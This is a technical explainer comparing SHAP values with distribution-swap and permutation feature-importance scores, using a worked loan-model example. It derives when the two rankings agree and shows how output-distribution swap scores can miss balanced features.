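# SHAP values and distribution-swap feature importance: how their rankings compare and what agreement shows

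## What do SHAP values and swap scores measure?

Feature importance is a family of machine learning methods that rank a trained model's inputs by how much they matter to its output. People use these rankings when a model is too complicated to read directly. For example, a bank may want to know which facts about applicants drive its loan decisions, and a geneticist may want to know which genes to study next. The rankings also help people remove inputs that contribute little and look for inputs that should not count, such as gender. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts with individual predictions and divides each one among the features. To compute a swap score, an analyst changes one feature's values and measures how much the model's output changes. Both methods can produce a ranking of features from most to least important, but the rankings may differ.

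### A loan model with two features

A trained model is a function. Numbers describing a case go in, and a number comes out; the numbers that go in are the features. Take a bank that predicts repayment from just two of them. Income is 1 for an applicant who earns above some line and 0 for anyone else. Record is 1 for an applicant who has never missed a payment and 0 otherwise. Suppose that training produced a logistic regression, a common kind of model that adds up weighted features:

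score = −1 + 2 × income + 1 × record

The score is in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of repayment to the chance of default. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns it into a predicted probability. A higher score always means a higher probability, as the software company Seldon notes in its documentation, but the same increase in score can raise the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting score. The bank then turns the probability into a class label by approving anyone at 0.60 or above.

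| Applicant | Income | Record | Score | Predicted probability | Class label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | approve |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | approve |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | refuse |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | refuse |

A clean record raises the score by 1 for every applicant. It raises the probability by 0.15 for high earners and by 0.23 for low earners, but it never changes the label. The record's importance therefore depends on which of these three outputs is being explained. The arithmetic below uses the rounded probabilities unless otherwise stated, and treats these four applicants as the whole dataset.

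### How SHAP divides a prediction

The average prediction is 0.595. Ana's is 0.88, which is 0.285 higher, and SHAP splits that difference between her income and her record. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for the split from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley worked out the rule in 1953 as a way to share a joint payoff among the players who earned it, and SHAP treats the features as the players.

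The rule needs a number v(S) for every set S of features, standing for the prediction with only those features available. One way to get it is to hold the features in S at Ana's values and average over the dataset's values for the rest. With no features available, v is the average prediction, 0.595. With income alone it is the mean of 0.88 and 0.73, or 0.805. With the record alone it is the mean of 0.88 and 0.50, or 0.69, and with both it is 0.88. The SHAP value of feature i is then

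φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins the set. The first is a weight. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain it through random orderings: if the features arrive one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three features it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. A SHAP value is therefore the average change that a feature makes on arrival, over all orders of arrival.

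Two features can arrive in only two orders, so each weight is 1/2.

- Income arriving first moves the prediction from 0.595 to 0.805, a change of 0.21. Arriving after the record, it moves it from 0.69 to 0.88, a change of 0.19. The SHAP value is the mean, 0.20.
- The record arriving first adds 0.095 (0.595 to 0.69). Arriving after income it adds 0.075 (0.805 to 0.88). The SHAP value is 0.085.

The two SHAP values sum to 0.285, exactly the difference between Ana's prediction and the average prediction. This holds for any model. In every order of arrival, the steps start at the average prediction and end at the actual one, so they add up to that difference, and averaging over the orders leaves the total unchanged.

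Income raises the probability slightly more when it is added first, because the features interact and income's effect on the probability depends on the record. The score is linear and has no interaction, so each SHAP value can be found with a shortcut from Lundberg and Lee, which multiplies the feature's weight by the difference between its value and its average. Ana's income gets 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 and her record gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which add up to the difference between her score of 2 and the average score of 0.5. Computing SHAP values for the label instead, with approval counted as 1, gives 0.5 for income and 0 for the record.

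Shapley proved that this rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total; players who contribute identically get equal shares; a player who never changes anything gets zero; and when two games merge into one, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. His proof leaves open the choice of v, which Sarpong and Commey regard as often the most consequential choice in the procedure. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so software usually samples orderings or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model, such as a decision tree.

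Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so computing v requires substitute values for the absent features. Interventional SHAP fills them in independently of the features held fixed, as in Ana's case. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values that are likely given the fixed ones. If high earners seldom missed payments, for example, it would supply a clean record more often when income was fixed at 1. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on whether one wants to explain a particular model or the patterns in the data behind it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional form and then assumed independence to make it computable. The interventional form is now more widely used because conditional distributions are hard to sample from, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee,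 Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025). The two forms give the same values when the features are independent, as they are among the four applicants, but can differ when they are not.

### From single predictions to a ranking

Nothing so far ranks the features of the model as a whole. For that, an analyst computes SHAP values for every row and combines them, an approach that *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) developed for tree-based models. Repeating Ana's calculation for the other three applicants gives:

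| Applicant | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of record | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | 0.085 | 0.285 |
| Ben | 0.22 | −0.085 | 0.135 |
| Carla | −0.20 | 0.105 | −0.095 |
| Dev | −0.22 | −0.105 | −0.325 |

The SHAP values in each column average to zero because positive and negative contributions cancel. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this. Mean absolute SHAP therefore measures the typical size of a feature's contribution, but not its direction. It is 0.21 for income and 0.095 for the record, so income ranks first.

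Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that ranking features this way has become popular, especially in scientific work, although the method began as a way to explain single cases. People often use only the order. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) argue in *Provably Stable Rankings with SHAP and LIME* that a scientist choosing which genes to study cares much more about which genes rank highest than about their exact scores.

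The ranking describes a fitted model, which may or may not represent the world accurately. Parr, Wilson and Hamrick (2020), in *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*, ran SHAP on four models of the same Boston housing data. Three of them fitted well, each explaining more than 85% of the variance in held-out prices. Yet SHAP ranked one feature first for the random forest and the boosted trees, and a different feature first for the support vector machine.

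### Changing a value and watching the output

Swapping shows what the model would output if one value were different. If we give Ana a low income and leave her record unchanged, her probability falls from 0.88 to 0.50. This is simpler than SHAP because it doesn't average over sets of features. In *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023) use the same kind of question to look for unfairness, such as what would have happened to a male loan applicant had he been female.

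To get from one applicant to a score for the feature, the analyst has to decide how to pick the new values. A shuffle randomly reassigns the column's existing values among the rows. This keeps the column's make-up intact, but many rows draw the same value they had before. If a two-valued feature has base rate p (the fraction of rows with the value 1), a shuffle changes about 2p(1 − p) of the rows, which is half of them at a base rate of 0.5 and only 18% at 0.1. An opposite-value swap, which Openja and colleagues use, replaces the value in each selected row with one from the feature's other category, so every selected row changes. The swap ratio r is the fraction of rows selected. This kind of swap can drastically alter the column's make-up, turning a base rate of 0.1 into 0.9 when applied to all rows.

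The analyst also has to decide what to compare after a swap, and the choice matters. Here is an opposite-value swap of income on all four applicants.

| Applicant | Income before | Income after | Probability before | Probability after | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

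A row-by-row score averages the last column, which gives 0.42. An output-distribution score compares the whole collection of predictions before and after the swap, ignoring which applicant received which prediction. The collection is 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 both times, so this score is zero under any measure of distance, even though every applicant's prediction changed substantially.

It would not be zero for every swap. If the analyst had changed only Ana and Ben, the outputs would be 0.50, 0.27, 0.50 and 0.27, which are lower overall. The two scores measure different things. A lender worried about its overall spread of decisions may want the score that compares distributions, as Openja and colleagues do, while an applicant may want the other.

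### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, the best-known method built on a shuffle, measures how much accuracy a model loses when one feature's values are shuffled among the rows. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) used it to interpret a model made of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. For each tree, he took the rows left out of its training, shuffled one variable among them and ran them down the tree. He then pooled the trees' votes and recorded the percentage rise in misclassified cases. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) defines permutation importance more generally as the model's average loss after the shuffle minus its average loss before.

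In one example, Breiman predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and a forest using that vote alone did about as well as one using all sixteen. In his diabetes data, variable 2 ranked as the most important by far, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. A forest using variable 2 alone misclassified 29.7% of cases, compared with 23.1% for one using every variable. Adding variable 8 to variable 2 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman's explanation was that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. A model can therefore rely on a feature even when a model trained without it would be about as accurate.

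Measuring accuracy requires the true outcomes, which SHAP and the other swap scores do not need. Suppose that Ana and Ben repaid their loans and that Carla and Dev defaulted. The bank's labels were right in all four cases, and after the income swap in the table they are wrong in all four, although the collection of outputs has not changed. Shuffling the record has the opposite effect. It changes some probabilities by as much as 0.23 but never flips a label, so the record's permutation importance, counted in misclassified cases, is zero. SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, a software manual, reports that Breiman and his collaborator Adele Cutler stopped using misclassification in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

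A feature can also affect a model's output without improving its accuracy if the model has learned a false pattern. For example, if the model has picked up a meaningless pattern in applicants' postcodes, shuffling the postcodes will change its predictions but may not make them less accurate. Postcode would then rank as important to the model on a score based on output, but as useless for prediction on permutation importance.

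### Quantitative Input Influence

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, published a year before SHAP appeared, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) combined random replacement and Shapley averaging in one framework. They wanted to find which inputs cause a system's decisions when the inputs are correlated. In their running example, a moving company uses a classifier to help it hire. The ability to lift heavy weights is correlated with being male, and both are correlated with being hired. The classifier approves 20% of women. Replacing every woman's gender with a random value does not change that figure, but replacing their lifting ability with random values raises it by 20%. This shows that the classifier uses lifting ability and not gender, which a correlation could not have revealed.

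They define an input's influence as the difference that such a replacement makes to a quantity of interest, which the analyst chooses. One choice is how often the input is pivotal, meaning that replacing it changes a person's decision, averaged over everyone, which gives a row-by-row score. Another is the rate of positive decisions in a group, regardless of who received them. In the loan example, drawing each applicant's income at random from the column would flip the label half the time on average, so the pivotal score would be 0.5. The expected approval rate would stay at 50%, so the group influence would be zero.

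Replacing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter in combination. Datta and colleagues describe a classifier that gives a positive result only for people who are both old and rich. For somebody young and poor, changing only age or only income doesn't change the result, though both inputs matter. They also used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people, replacing any one feature by itself had no effect on the result. They therefore randomised sets of inputs together, recorded how much each input added to the effect of a set, and averaged those additions with the Shapley formula.

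For a single person's prediction, this gives the same values as interventional SHAP, but it starts from the full prediction and randomises features instead of revealing them. Ana's prediction is 0.88. Randomising income first lowers it by 0.19, to 0.69, and then randomising the record lowers it by another 0.095. In the other order, randomising the record lowers it by 0.075 and randomising income by 0.21. The averages are 0.20 for income and 0.085 for the record, which are the SHAP values already worked out for her. Lundberg and Lee counted Quantitative Input Influence among the existing methods that theirs unified.

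On the census data, marital status had the highest average influence, followed by occupation, relationship and capital gain, with gender and race well below. Datta and colleagues also trained two logistic regressions, one with gender as an input and one without it. Removing gender reduced its influence from 0.036 to exactly zero. The mutual information between gender and the decision, a measure of their statistical association, fell only from 0.045 to 0.043, because other inputs still contained information about gender.

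The framework is useful for comparing methods because an analyst can change any of its four parts: the quantity of interest, the source of the replacement values, the measure of difference, and the way of combining results over sets of inputs. Interventional SHAP examines one row's prediction, draws replacement values at random, measures difference by subtraction, and combines results with the Shapley average. An output-distribution score examines the whole distribution of outputs, measures difference with a distance between distributions, and does not average over sets. Datta and colleagues had suggested such distances for systems whose output is a probability distribution. The opposite-value swap departs slightly from their scheme, in which the replacement value does not depend on the value it replaces. When a SHAP ranking and a swap ranking disagree, at least three of the four parts may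 be responsible.

### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is the Spearman correlation, named after the psychologist Charles Spearman. For m features without ties it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m(m² − 1))

It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and unrelated rankings average 0. Suppose that the bank adds two features, age and loan size, and obtains these ranks:

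| Feature | Rank by mean absolute SHAP | Rank by swap score | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Record | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Loan size | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 2, and m(m² − 1) is 4 × 15 = 60, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Squaring makes one long move count for more than several short ones. If the swap score had ranked income last and each of the others one place higher, the squared differences would be 9, 1, 1 and 1, and the correlation would drop to 1 − 72/60 = −0.2, even though the other three features stayed in the same order.

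The formula gives no special weight to the top of the list. Exchanging age and loan size would also have produced 0.8, though a bank that acts only on the leading feature would care far more about the exchange of income and record. High values also arise easily by chance with so few features. Of the 24 ways to order four features, 4 score 0.8 or higher against any given ranking, so a random ordering has a one in six chance of doing so.

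## How is a distribution-swap score computed, and what can it miss?

Openja and colleagues test every column in the same way, whereas many searches for unfairness in a model start from a list of sensitive features, such as race and gender. They consider a feature a possible source of bias if the distribution of the model's outputs before the swap is far from the distribution after it. If the distance is zero, they conclude that the feature is not a source of bias. This conclusion can be wrong, because a model can base every decision on a single feature and still produce a distance of zero when that feature is swapped.

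### The single-feature algorithm

Openja and colleagues first removed highly correlated features from each dataset. They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the rows and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this ten times with a different tenth for testing. For each feature, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Split the feature's range at its midpoint, halfway between the smallest and largest values, to form two categories. A two-valued feature already has them.
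2. Select a fraction r of the test rows at random. The default swap ratio is 0.5, and the experiments used 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.
3. In each selected row, replace the feature's value with a random one from the other category, and leave the rest of the row alone.
4. Cancel any replacement that moves the value further than a set limit.
5. Run the model on the altered data and measure how far the distribution of outputs has moved.

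Suppose ages run from 17 to 70. The boundary is the midpoint, 43.5, so a selected 20-year-old would receive a random age from the group above 43.5. The boundary's position matters a great deal, but Openja and colleagues put it at 30 in their own example with these ages, which doesn't match their equation.

The word "swap" is also ambiguous. Openja and colleagues take it from the literature on data privacy, where two records exchange values, so the column keeps the same contents. Their formula instead gives each selected row a new value without an exchange between rows. In their example, male becomes female and vice versa. The calculations below follow the formula.

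The limit in step 4 is meant to keep the altered rows realistic. For example, it might block a change in capital gain from 2,000 to 0. Openja and colleagues set the limit to 0.2 in their experiments and say the "80% rule" motivated that choice. That rule of thumb from US employment law compares the rates at which employers select different groups, and has no obvious connection to how far an input should move. Openja and colleagues exempt two-valued features from the limit. Changing one counts as a distance of 1, so a limit of 0.2 would have blocked every swap.

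This puts numeric features at a disadvantage. For a feature whose values are spread evenly over a range rescaled to 0–1, a swap goes through only if the old and new values lie on opposite sides of 0.5 and within 0.2 of each other, which happens with probability (0.2² / 2) / 0.5² = 0.08. The swap would therefore change 8% of the selected rows for this feature, compared with all of them for a two-valued feature.

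The limit may not have worked this way in practice. Openja and colleagues list school absences, which range from 0 to 93, among the features with the largest single-swap distances in their data on Portuguese pupils. If they measured distance in days, no swap could have passed, since any change is at least 1. If they measured it as a fraction of the range, a pupil below the midpoint would have needed at least 28 absences to cross it. Neither reading easily explains a high score, so the published description of the limit is probably incomplete.

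### Four distances

Write P(y) for the share of outputs equal to y before the swap and Q(y) for the share afterwards. Openja and colleagues use four measures of the distance between P and Q:

- **Hellinger distance:** √( ½ Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))² )
- **Total variation distance:** ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|
- **Jensen-Shannon divergence:** ½ Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/M(y)), where M is the average of P and Q
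- **Wasserstein distance:** ∫ |F(y) − G(y)| dy, where F(y) and G(y) are the shares of outputs at or below y before and after the swap

Total variation is the smallest share of outputs that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far those outputs would have to move. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) defines it by matching the points of one distribution with those of the other so that the total movement is as small as possible. For two lists of numbers of equal length, this matching sorts both lists and pairs the numbers in order, and the distance is the average gap between paired numbers.

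For the bank's four applicants, switching only Ana's and Ben's incomes to the opposite value changes the outputs from 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 to 0.27, 0.27, 0.50 and 0.50. P therefore assigns probability ¼ to each of the four original values, and Q assigns ½ to each of 0.27 and 0.50.

- **Hellinger:** the squared differences between the roots are 0.043 twice and 0.25 twice, which sum to 0.586. Half of that is 0.293, and its square root is 0.54.
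- **Total variation:** the four differences are 0.25 each, and half their sum is 0.50.
- **Jensen-Shannon:** M is 0.375 at the lower two values and 0.125 at the upper two. The sums for P and Q are 0.144 and 0.288, and their average is 0.22.
- **Wasserstein:** the gaps between the sorted lists are 0, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.38, and their average is 0.21.

Now suppose the two highest outputs before the swap had been 0.51 and 0.52 instead of 0.73 and 0.88, with the same four outputs after the swap.

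| Distance | Original example | High outputs at 0.51 and 0.52 | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Wasserstein | 0.21 | 0.065 | 1 |

Only the Wasserstein distance responds to how far the outputs move. The other three depend on how much of the distribution sits at each value, so a shift of 0.01 counts the same as a shift of 0.5 if both lead to a new value. (The Wasserstein maximum of 1 applies because these outputs are probabilities.)

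In practice the first three also depend on how the outputs are binned. A logistic regression with numeric inputs rarely gives two people the same probability, so an analyst has to group the outputs into bins before comparing shares. With two bins split at 0.5, the original example has ¼ of its outputs in the lower bin before the swap and ½ after it, so the total variation is 0.25 instead of 0.50. Openja and colleagues define their distances as sums over outputs but give no bin width with the definitions.

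### Why a full shuffle can score zero

Shuffling a feature is the easiest way to see the biggest weakness of an output-distribution score. If a feature X is independent of all the other features, Z, then each combination of values has probability P(x) × P(z).

A full shuffle rearranges the values in X's column and leaves the other columns alone, so P(x) and P(z) both stay the same. It pairs x and z at random, so each combination has probability P(x) × P(z), as it did before. The model therefore receives the same mix of inputs and produces the same mix of outputs. The distance between the two underlying output distributions is zero under all four measures for any model, however heavily it relies on X.

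In a finite dataset this holds on average but not for every shuffle. There are six ways to assign the two high incomes among the bank's four applicants. In four of them, one high income goes to someone with a clean record and the other to someone without, and the outputs are the original four. In the other two, both go to applicants with the same kind of record, and the total variation distance is 0.5. Across all six, each of the four probabilities still makes up a quarter of the outputs. With thousands of rows, such uneven assignments become rare and the distance shrinks towards zero. The remaining distance is noise, but sorting features by their scores will still produce a ranking from it.

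Row-by-row scores and permutation importance avoid this problem because they keep track of which applicant received which output.

### The base-rate formula

The shuffle result doesn't apply to the opposite-value swap, because the swap changes the mix of values in the column. How much that mix changes depends on the feature's base rate, and the effect on the score follows from the definitions.

Let a two-valued feature have base rate p and be independent of the other features. A random fraction r of the rows swap values. The 1s that remain are the p(1 − r) that the swap left alone, plus the r(1 − p) that used to be 0s. The new base rate is therefore

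p(1 − r) + r(1 − p) = p + r(1 − 2p)

Let G₁ be the distribution of outputs when every row has the value 1, and G₀ the distribution when every row has the value 0. Because the feature is independent of the rest, the original outputs are a mixture of the two, with weight p on G₁ and 1 − p on G₀. After the swap they are a mixture of the same two distributions with the new base rate as the weight. Subtracting one mixture from the other leaves

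r(1 − 2p) × (G₁ − G₀)

Total variation and Wasserstein both add up absolute differences, so the constant comes out in front:

score = r × |1 − 2p| × distance between G₁ and G₀

The last factor reflects what the model does with the feature. The middle factor depends only on how common each value is in the data, and it is zero for a balanced feature (p = 0.5). Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon don't scale as simply, but they are also zero for a balanced feature because the two mixtures are identical.

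This is a serious gap in a tool meant to detect bias. Suppose a model approves every man and refuses every woman, and the applicants are half men and half women. If everyone's recorded gender is swapped, the model approves every woman and refuses every man. The approval rate is 50% both times, so the score is zero. If 60% of the applicants were men, a swap ratio of 0.5 would give a total variation score of 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1, which is still small for a feature that determines every decision.

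The factor can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that 45% of the bank's applicants have high incomes and 90% have clean records, independently of each other. Income changes the predicted probability by 0.388 on average, and the record changes it by 0.194. With a swap ratio of 0.5, the Wasserstein scores are:

- **Income:** 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.388 = 0.019
- **Record:** 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.194 = 0.078

The record scores four times as high as income although its effect is half as large.

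Under these two distances, the swap ratio multiplies every such feature's score by the same factor, so changing the ratio changes the scores but not their order. Openja and colleagues found that the distances grew with the fraction of rows swapped. A high ratio also makes rare values much more common. If 1% of rows have the value 1, swapping half the rows raises that share to 50%, and the score then describes the model's behaviour in a population very unlike the real one.

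These results are noisy when the test set is small. Suppose 15 of 30 rows have the value 1 and the analyst swaps 15 rows at random. The selection will usually contain more of one value than the other, so chance alone moves the base rate by nearly 8 percentage points on average. The formula predicts about the same shift for a feature with a base rate of 0.42. The Cleveland heart data, one of the four datasets, covers about 300 patients, so each test set would have had roughly 30.

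### Skewed numeric features

The same formula covers a numeric feature if p is the share of rows above the midpoint. G₁ is then the distribution of outputs when every row gets a value drawn from the upper category, and G₀ is the corresponding distribution for the lower category. This assumes the draws follow the frequencies in the data. Cancelled swaps make the score smaller, and the score still misses a balanced feature because upward and downward moves are cancelled equally often.

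A numeric feature with a symmetric distribution has about half its rows on each side of the midpoint, so it scores close to zero. But if incomes are skewed, running from $0 to $200,000 with 95% of applicants below the $100,000 midpoint, p is 0.05. Swapping half the rows then raises the share above the midpoint from 5% to 50%, and many of the new incomes are far above the old ones. Unless the limit blocks these changes, the score will be large even if the model gives income only a modest weight.

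A single row can have the same effect. Adding one applicant who earns $1 million raises the midpoint to $500,000. That applicant is then the only one in the upper category, so the swap gives every other selected applicant an income of $1 million.

Splitting at the median would avoid that, but it would put half the rows on each side and reduce the score of every independent numeric feature to about zero. In the age example, moving the boundary from 30 changes p, and therefore the score, even though the model stays the same.

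### Hellinger values above the maximum

All of this assumes that Openja and colleagues compared distributions of outputs, as their definitions state, but some of their published numbers cast doubt on that. Their tables for the two-feature swap, which also changes an assumed mediator, give the sum of two distances for each pair of features. A Hellinger distance is at most 1, so the sum should be at most 2. But the table for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, gives 2.58 for age with number of prior offences and 2.27 for age with degree of charge. In the table for the Bank dataset, which covers a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, seven values exceed 2, the largest being 2.51.

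The smaller values in the COMPAS table are also suspect. The total variation between two distributions is at least the square of their Hellinger distance, so when two distances are summed, the total variation sum must be at least half the square of the Hellinger sum. Race with sex has a Hellinger value of 0.66, which requires a total variation of at least 0.22, but the table gives 0.07. All ten COMPAS pairs fail this check.

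One possible explanation is that the code applied the Hellinger formula row by row to two lists of predictions, instead of to two sets of shares. The result would then grow with the square root of the number of rows. If every prediction rose from 0.4 to 0.5, the formula would give 0.29 for 30 rows and 1.29 for 600. This fits the tables, where the heart data has no Hellinger value above 0.39 and COMPAS, with more than 10,000 defendants, has the highest value.

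The total variation figures are harder to explain as row-by-row sums. The same change in 600 predictions would give a sum of 30, but all the published values are below 1. Openja and colleagues would have had to average the measure over the rows or compute it from histograms instead.

It is unclear whether they compared histograms or lists of predictions. They say their code and intermediate results are in a public repository, and the distance functions there should settle this. If they compared predictions row by row, the weaknesses derived above would not apply. A balanced feature could then score highly, and the base-rate formula would not describe their published rankings.

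### Distribution-based sensitivity analysis

Engineers had already worked on a similar problem in sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs that account for the variation in a computer model's output. Its best-known measures, the Sobol' indices, divide the output's variance among the inputs. Emanuele Borgonovo proposed a measure called delta that uses the output's whole distribution instead. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) explains that the analyst fixes one input at a value, takes half the area between the new output density and the original one, and averages this over the input's possible values. Half that area is the total variation distance, one of the four distances that Openja and colleagues use.

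Delta differs from the swap score because it compares the distribution with a feature fixed at one value to the original mixture, then averages the distance over the feature's values. For an independent feature that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, fixing it at 1 gives the distribution G₁, and fixing it at 0 gives G₀. If T is the total variation between G₁ and G₀, their distances from the mixture are (1 − p) × T and p × T. Weighting these distances by p and 1 − p gives a delta of 2p(1 − p) × T, which depends on the base rate in almost the opposite way to the swap score.

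| Base rate p | Delta | Swap score, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 × T | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 × T | 0.20 × T |
| 0.10 | 0.18 × T | 0.40 × T |
| 0.01 | 0.02 × T | 0.49 × T |

Delta is highest for balanced features and lowest for rare ones. According to *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025), delta always lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only when the output is independent of the input. So the distribution-swap score can miss balanced features because it swaps values for their opposites, not because it compares distributions.

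Like total variation, though, delta does not depend on how far outputs move. The review notes that taking the logarithm of the output leaves delta unchanged but substantially changes the interpretation of the Sobol' indices. This is convenient when the choice of scale is arbitrary. In the loan example, delta would be the same for log odds as for probabilities. But income and record also have the same delta, 0.5, although income moves the probabilities about twice as far.

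Other distances can give income and the record different scores. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) describes the PAWN index, which takes the largest gap between the cumulative distributions and then summarises the gaps, for example by their mean. For the four applicants, it gives 0.5 for income and 0.25 for the record. Replacing total variation with the Wasserstein distance, the basic measure of optimal transport, gives 0.21 and 0.095. These equal the features' mean absolute SHAP values, whereas the opposite-value swap gives both features zero.

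The choice of measure can also change rankings in real applications. The 2025 review compared delta with other summaries for PTW, a model of metal strength. Inputs 4 and 8 were unimportant either way, but delta ranked input 7 second instead of input 3.

Sources disagree about whether delta requires independent inputs. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) lists independence as an assumption, while *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) presents delta as a way to avoid the independence requirement of Sobol' indices. The definition does work for correlated inputs, but it then measures association. Suppose a model uses income and ignores postcode, and the two are correlated. Fixing the postcode changes the likely incomes and therefore the outputs, so postcode gets a delta above zero. Swapping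 the postcodes changes no predictions, so the swap score is exactly zero.

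## When must the two rankings agree?

If a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, and one feature's mean absolute SHAP is more than twice another's, a row-by-row shuffle score must rank the two features in the same order as SHAP. The output-distribution score has no such guarantee, and can be zero for a feature whose mean absolute SHAP is fifty times the other feature's. Both results follow from the definitions with a little algebra.

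### SHAP values in an additive model

An additive model has the form

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

Each g is the effect of one feature and depends only on that feature. In a linear model, g is a coefficient times the feature's value, but in other additive models it can be any curve or list of values. The bank's score, for example, would stay additive if the bank subtracted nothing for a small loan, 0.2 for a medium one and 1 for a large one.

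Take independent features to begin with. In an additive model, v(S), the prediction with only the features in S available, is the constant c, plus the actual effects of the features in S, plus the average effects of all the others. When feature i joins S, its actual effect replaces its average effect and nothing else changes. The change is therefore the same whichever features arrived earlier, and averaging over the orders of arrival leaves it alone:

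φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − average of gᵢ

This extends Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for linear models to effects of any shape. If the three loan sizes are equally common, the average effect is −0.4 and the SHAP values are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6. Mean absolute SHAP is the average of their absolute values, 0.4. This is the mean absolute deviation of the effect, which measures how much the effect varies from row to row. A feature therefore ranks low if its effect is large but the same in nearly every row.

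The formula doesn't require independent features. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that interventional SHAP recovers the separate effects of an additive model no matter how strongly the features depend on each other. With interventional SHAP, each feature's average effect is the same whichever other features are held fixed, which is not true of conditional SHAP.

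*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects to using Shapley values for non-additive models, but finds that they seem to match intuitions about importance when the model is additive.

All this concerns exact SHAP values, but most software estimates them. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares two estimators. One adds features in a random order and gets the additive parts of a model exactly right from a single ordering, because adding a feature changes those parts by the same amount in every ordering, but the kernel estimator, which fits a weighted regression to a sample of feature sets, does not. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested SHAP and several other methods on thousands of synthetic tasks where they could work out the right answer from the model's formula.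 All the methods eventually failed, especially when features interacted. So even on an additive model, the two rankings can still disagree because of error in the SHAP estimate.

### The shuffle score as a mean difference

In an additive model, changing feature i from x to x′ in one row changes the output by gᵢ(x′) − gᵢ(x), since every other term stays the same. A shuffle draws x′ at random from the same column, so the row-by-row score is the average absolute difference between two independent draws of gᵢ. This is the mean difference, which Corrado Gini introduced in 1912.

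The three loan sizes give nine equally likely pairs of old and new values. Three pairs leave the size unchanged. The other six change the score by 0.2, 0.8 or 1, each twice, so the mean absolute change is 4/9, or about 0.44. The mean absolute SHAP value was 0.40.

A single shuffle of a small dataset can give a result far from this figure. The average over all possible shuffles equals it, because each row is equally likely to receive any value in the column, including its own. Analysts therefore usually repeat the shuffle several times.

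### The factor of two

Write M for a feature's mean absolute SHAP and D for its row-by-row shuffle score. Then

M ≤ D ≤ 2M

A row's SHAP value is its effect minus the average effect. This equals the average of the differences between the row's effect and the effects it might receive in a shuffle. By Jensen's inequality, the size of that average is at most the average size of the differences. Averaging over the rows gives the lower bound, M ≤ D.

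The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality. The distance between two drawn effects is at most the sum of their distances from the average. Each of those distances is M on average, so D ≤ 2M.

Cerone and Dragomir (2007), in *Bounds for the r-Weighted Gini Mean Difference of an Empirical Distribution*, state the same inequality for any weighted list of numbers, though they define the mean difference as half of the quantity used here. They also give a tighter upper bound, which replaces the average with the median, the reference point that makes the total distance smallest. For the loan sizes, this lowers the upper bound from 0.80 to 0.67.

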